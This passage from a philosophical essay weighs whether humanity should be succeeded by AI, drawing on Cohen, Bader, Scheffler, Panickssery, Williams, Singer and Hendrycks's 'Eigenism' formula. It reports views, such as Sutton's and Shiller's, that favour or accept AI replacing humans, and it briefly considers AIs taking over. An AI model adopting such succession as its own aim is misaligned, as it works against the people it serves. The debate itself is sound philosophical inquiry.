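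Applied to humanity, Cohen's rule would justify refusing AI successors who were slightly better than people, but not necessarily ones who were far better. Shiller thinks artificial lives could be greatly superior, so he might accept the rule and still recommend replacement. Whether the rule favors keeping humanity depends largely on how much extra weight humanity gets, and Bader notes that the size of this bias still needs an explanation.

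Bader also shows that the rule leads to strange results, because a replacement gets extra weight too once it exists. Suppose the city makes a mistake and builds the library worth 70. If its extra weight is also 15, the city should no longer replace it with the one worth 80, which is only 10 better. Looking back, people could say they lost 60 plus 15 and gained 70 plus 15. So people who were right to oppose the new library should apparently be glad, once it exists, that it was built.

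The same would happen with AI successors. People might be right to resist them, but Cohen's rule would protect the AIs as soon as they had taken over. Opponents of succession warn that later generations might be content with a worse world. Those generations wouldn't need to be ignorant or confused to keep it, since they would be following the same principle that made the change wrong.

Another odd result is that, on Bader's reading, Cohen's bias gives people no reason to regret a replacement they cannot prevent. If Sutton is right that nobody can prevent succession, the bias would give people no reason to mourn humanity. Yet people mourn their parents, even though they always knew their parents would die.

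Bader thinks Cohen went wrong by treating the importance of existing things as an additional amount of value. He suggests that existing things instead have a status people should respect. Most people already think about individuals this way. A doctor can't kill a patient to free a bed for someone who would have a happier life. But it is less clear what respect requires when nobody dies early. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity would end without anyone treating a living person as replaceable.

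*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) offers another explanation of the wish to keep things. People grow attached to things that are part of their lives, including some that aren't especially valuable, and losing them hurts. This explains mourning better than Cohen's rule does. But it gives a reason to preserve humanity only as long as somebody is attached to humanity. It is a good argument against replacing people quickly and a much weaker one against a slow decline over a thousand years, because the last few humans might not mind.

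Sass (2021) observes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by valuing a thing's history. A perfect copy of the Parthenon would lack the original's 2,500 years of history. Humanity has a longer history than any machine, but AIs that learned from human books and built on human science might be part of that history.

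Cohen's examples may not support his principle. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that ordinary views about value explain people's judgments about these examples as well as his principle does. The paper offers a different example that does support the principle, but only for people who already share Cohen's attitude.

Humanity is also harder to defend in this way than a library, because it includes war and torture as well as music and friendship. Bader asks whether people who are biased in favor of existing good things should also be biased against existing bad ones. Someone who gives the good things extra weight because they exist should explain why the bad things don't count extra too.

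### Work that needs someone to come after

The end of humanity might also take something from people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. Scheffler thought that many people would lose the motivation to look for a cure for cancer or reform the schools, even though the disaster wouldn't shorten their own lives.

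The asteroid would kill their children and friends, so grief might explain the reaction. Scheffler therefore considered a world, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He still expected despair and a loss of purpose. If he is right, people rely on strangers who don't exist yet to make much of what they do worthwhile.

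The last generations might have plenty of money and company but no longer find their work worth doing. This is another reason to think Shiller underestimates what they would sacrifice.

Scheffler was predicting how people would feel, and he may have overestimated their despair. They could still enjoy gardening and dinner with friends. People already know that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and few stop working because of it. But that leaves hundreds of millions of years for successors, so their reaction may not be good evidence of how they would respond to an end within a lifetime.

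Suppose that conscious AIs would live on in Scheffler's infertile world. Some projects would regain their point. A historian could finish her book for readers who would care about it, and a composer could write for machines that loved music. Cancer research would still be pointless unless the AIs could get cancer. A man writing down family stories for his grandchildren wants those particular readers, so AI readers might not console him, however interested they were.

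Heirs can also be too capable to need what people leave them. A scientist today can hope that people in 2100 will build on her results. If superintelligent machines could work out everything she knows in an afternoon, she would have successors but nothing useful to give them, even if humans survived alongside the machines. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to want heirs who need something from them, and to oppose becoming unnecessary as well as going extinct.

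### Taking humanity's side

In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes AI successors because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilize her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. Her opposition doesn't depend on what AIs would lack, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans.

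Panickssery cares more about whether successors are descended from us and have our consent than about what they are made of. She would accept very gradual human improvement, like the evolution of humans from chimps, as long as each generation endorsed the next and gave birth to it. She contrasts this with a world where chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over. She thinks she might even accept descendants who had evolved in a computer simulation of her family, provided that everyone in it was fully real.

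One reader objected that people have other hardwired preferences. He said he has an inborn wish to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Having a drive doesn't mean one should endorse it, which is a good reply to the claim that loyalty to humans is justified because it is innate. But most people who love their families still approve of that love after thinking it over, and few approve of their wish for revenge.

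The comparison with family is also weak because people love particular relatives, and they haven't met the humans of the year 3000, who will be about as closely related to them as to everyone else now living. Someone could be fiercely loyal to everybody alive today and not mind whether their distant successors are human. Panickssery replies in the discussion that most people want their descendants to exist. That is probably true of their grandchildren, and it is a reason not to force replacement on anyone, but it is a weaker reason to insist that humans run the galaxy forever.

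Another reader proposed a compromise: people who want ordinary lives with their families could have everything within a billion light years, and people who want to maximize value impartially could have the rest. If the reachable universe extends about 10 billion light years, as someone else suggested, the first group would get roughly a thousandth of its volume, which should be plenty. Panickssery answered that these people don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

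The philosopher Bernard Williams famously defended loyalty to humans in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted aliens come to Earth and conclude that the world would be better without humans. He thought that a human who agreed to help them would have missed something, and that the natural question to ask that person is "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his work on animals, replied that people have always asked this question in wars and witch hunts to silence anyone who doubts their own group. His answer was that we should be on the side of whoever is doing right. He found it very hard to believe that a wise and fair judge would ever need to remove humanity, but he thought people should accept being removed if there really were no other way to prevent far greater misery. Lavazza and Vilaça quote a remark of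 Singer's that fits this view. If the Earth has the only sentient life there will ever be, he says, our judgment of how well the universe has gone should depend entirely on how well things have gone for sentient beings here, and he doesn't require those beings to be human.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to win. He thinks this is because people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who plan to violate those rights aren't as superior as they think. Someone could therefore fight the aliens without being partial to humans. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace people by force.

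A better test of whether someone is partial to humans is to imagine aliens who politely offer everyone a long and comfortable life in exchange for a promise to have no children. If you would still refuse because you want there to be humans in the future, concern for rights can't fully explain your refusal, and you are on humanity's side in Williams's sense.

### Would the same loyalty excuse racism?

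A racist could use many of Panickssery's words. He might say that he prefers his own kind, that the preference is innate and that he has nothing against anyone else. If those words don't excuse him, they can't by themselves excuse someone who prefers humans to AIs.

Alexander says it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. He is right, but self-defense is easy to justify, and the example doesn't show that it is acceptable for people to prefer their own kind when nobody is attacking them.

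Williams thought that human loyalty differs from racism because racists usually feel they need further reasons for their preference. They claim that another race is less intelligent or less honest, and the claims turn out to be excuses. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Williams's description fits many racists, but some would admit that they have no further reason, and this wouldn't make their preference any better.

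A more promising difference is that racism wrongs people who already exist, while declining to build AIs wrongs nobody. This gives people much more freedom before conscious machines exist than after. Once they do exist, loyalty to humans can't justify tormenting or enslaving them, just as loving your own children doesn't justify hurting anyone else's.

Even this doesn't completely answer the charge. If settlers choosing frozen embryos for an empty planet insisted on embryos of their own race, they wouldn't harm anybody who exists, but many people would still find their choice ugly. This is probably because race has so little to do with what makes people good neighbors, friends or parents. Loyalty makes more sense when it follows real relationships, such as having raised someone or faced dangers together.

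Humans may have more of these relationships with one another than with a newly built machine, but they don't have them with every human, and they have some with non-humans. If an AI had helped raise three generations of a family, the family might reasonably care more about it than about a human stranger. So the more people rely on such relationships to distinguish their loyalty from racism, the less that loyalty can justify excluding every AI.

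### Measuring loyalty by connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to put this kind of loyalty into a formula. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, treats a person's identity as a pattern of information that includes memories, values and relationships. Other people carry parts of it. Your spouse, for example, may remember years of your life that nobody else knows about. To judge an outcome, you add up everyone's well-being, but you give more weight to those who carry more of your pattern:

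*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w*(*i*) is how well being *i* is doing, and *c*(*i*) is its connection to your pattern, from 0 to 1. An egoist sets the connection to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it to 1 for every sentient being, so that everyone's well-being counts equally. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent in a burning building may save her own child instead of two strangers, but strangers still count.

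He measures connection with a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing credit among people who produce something together. Each person gets credit for what they add to what the others already provide. If the pattern consists of independent pieces, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it.

Hendrycks applies the formula to communities as well as individuals. Suppose a community has two members, Ana and Ben, and its pattern has 100 equal pieces. They share 40 pieces of common knowledge, such as their language. Ana alone carries 30, including the songs her grandmother taught her, and Ben alone carries the other 30. Ana gets credit for her own 30 pieces and half of the 40 shared ones, which is 50 out of 100, so her connection is 0.5. Ben's is the same. If each has a well-being of 8, the community's score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.

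Now suppose 1,000 AIs replace them. The AIs know the language but none of the songs or stories, and each has a well-being of 10. They divide the credit for the 40 common pieces, so each has a connection of 0.04 out of 100, or 0.0004. Together they score 1,000 × 0.0004 × 10 = 4. The table compares this with some other replacements.

| Who exists | Well-being of each | Share of the pattern that survives | Utilitarian total | Eigenist score |
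|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 8 | 100% | 16 | 8 |
| 1,000 AIs that know only the language | 10 | 40% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 AIs that know only the language | 10 | 40% | 10,000,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 happier AIs that know only the language | 25 | 40% | 25,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 AIs that carry the whole pattern | 10 | 100% | 10,000 | 10 |

Hendrycks divides the same credit among however many AIs there are, so a million AIs score no more than a thousand. This avoids the conclusion that people should give way to a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. Under the utilitarian total, a large enough number of such AIs would always outweigh people.

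But the formula limits only the effect of numbers, not how happy the successors can be. In the example, AIs that know only the language outscore Ana and Ben if their well-being is above 20. An AI a thousand times as happy as Ana could carry 1 percent of the pattern and score 80, ten times as much as the people it replaced. Hendrycks discusses an AI that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than humans can, and says a city shouldn't sell its parks to feed it, because it has no connection to the community. But an AI that had learned the city's language and read its newspapers would have some connection to it.

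The last row is harder for people who want to keep humanity. Under Hendrycks's formula, replacing Ana and Ben with slightly happier AIs that remembered every song and story would be an improvement. Hendrycks could answer that copies usually lose something, since he expects connection to fade as information passes from one carrier to another. He also leaves open whether the formula should count all information or only what belongs to a mind. But if nothing important were lost, the formula would still favor the replacement, because it protects people's pattern, whereas Panickssery wants to protect the people themselves and their children.

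The formula also has troubling implications for humans. Connection is a poor guide to how much someone's pain matters, even if it may be a good guide to personal choices. Someone with severe dementia has lost many of the memories that connected her to her community, so her suffering would count for less in the community's score. An immigrant who had just arrived would also count for less than a neighbor whose family had lived there for centuries. Hendrycks says that discounted doesn't mean erased, but most people think a hospital or a court should give these people full weight.

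Hendrycks wants AIs to join human society slowly, by taking on specific roles and building long relationships with particular people. Until then, he would restrict their autonomy. If this worked, the AIs would have their own reasons to look after humans, because their identity would depend partly on the people they knew. People might also grow fond of them and eventually trust them to run more of the world. This outcome could satisfy someone who feared losing human history and friendship, but not someone who wanted humans to remain in charge.
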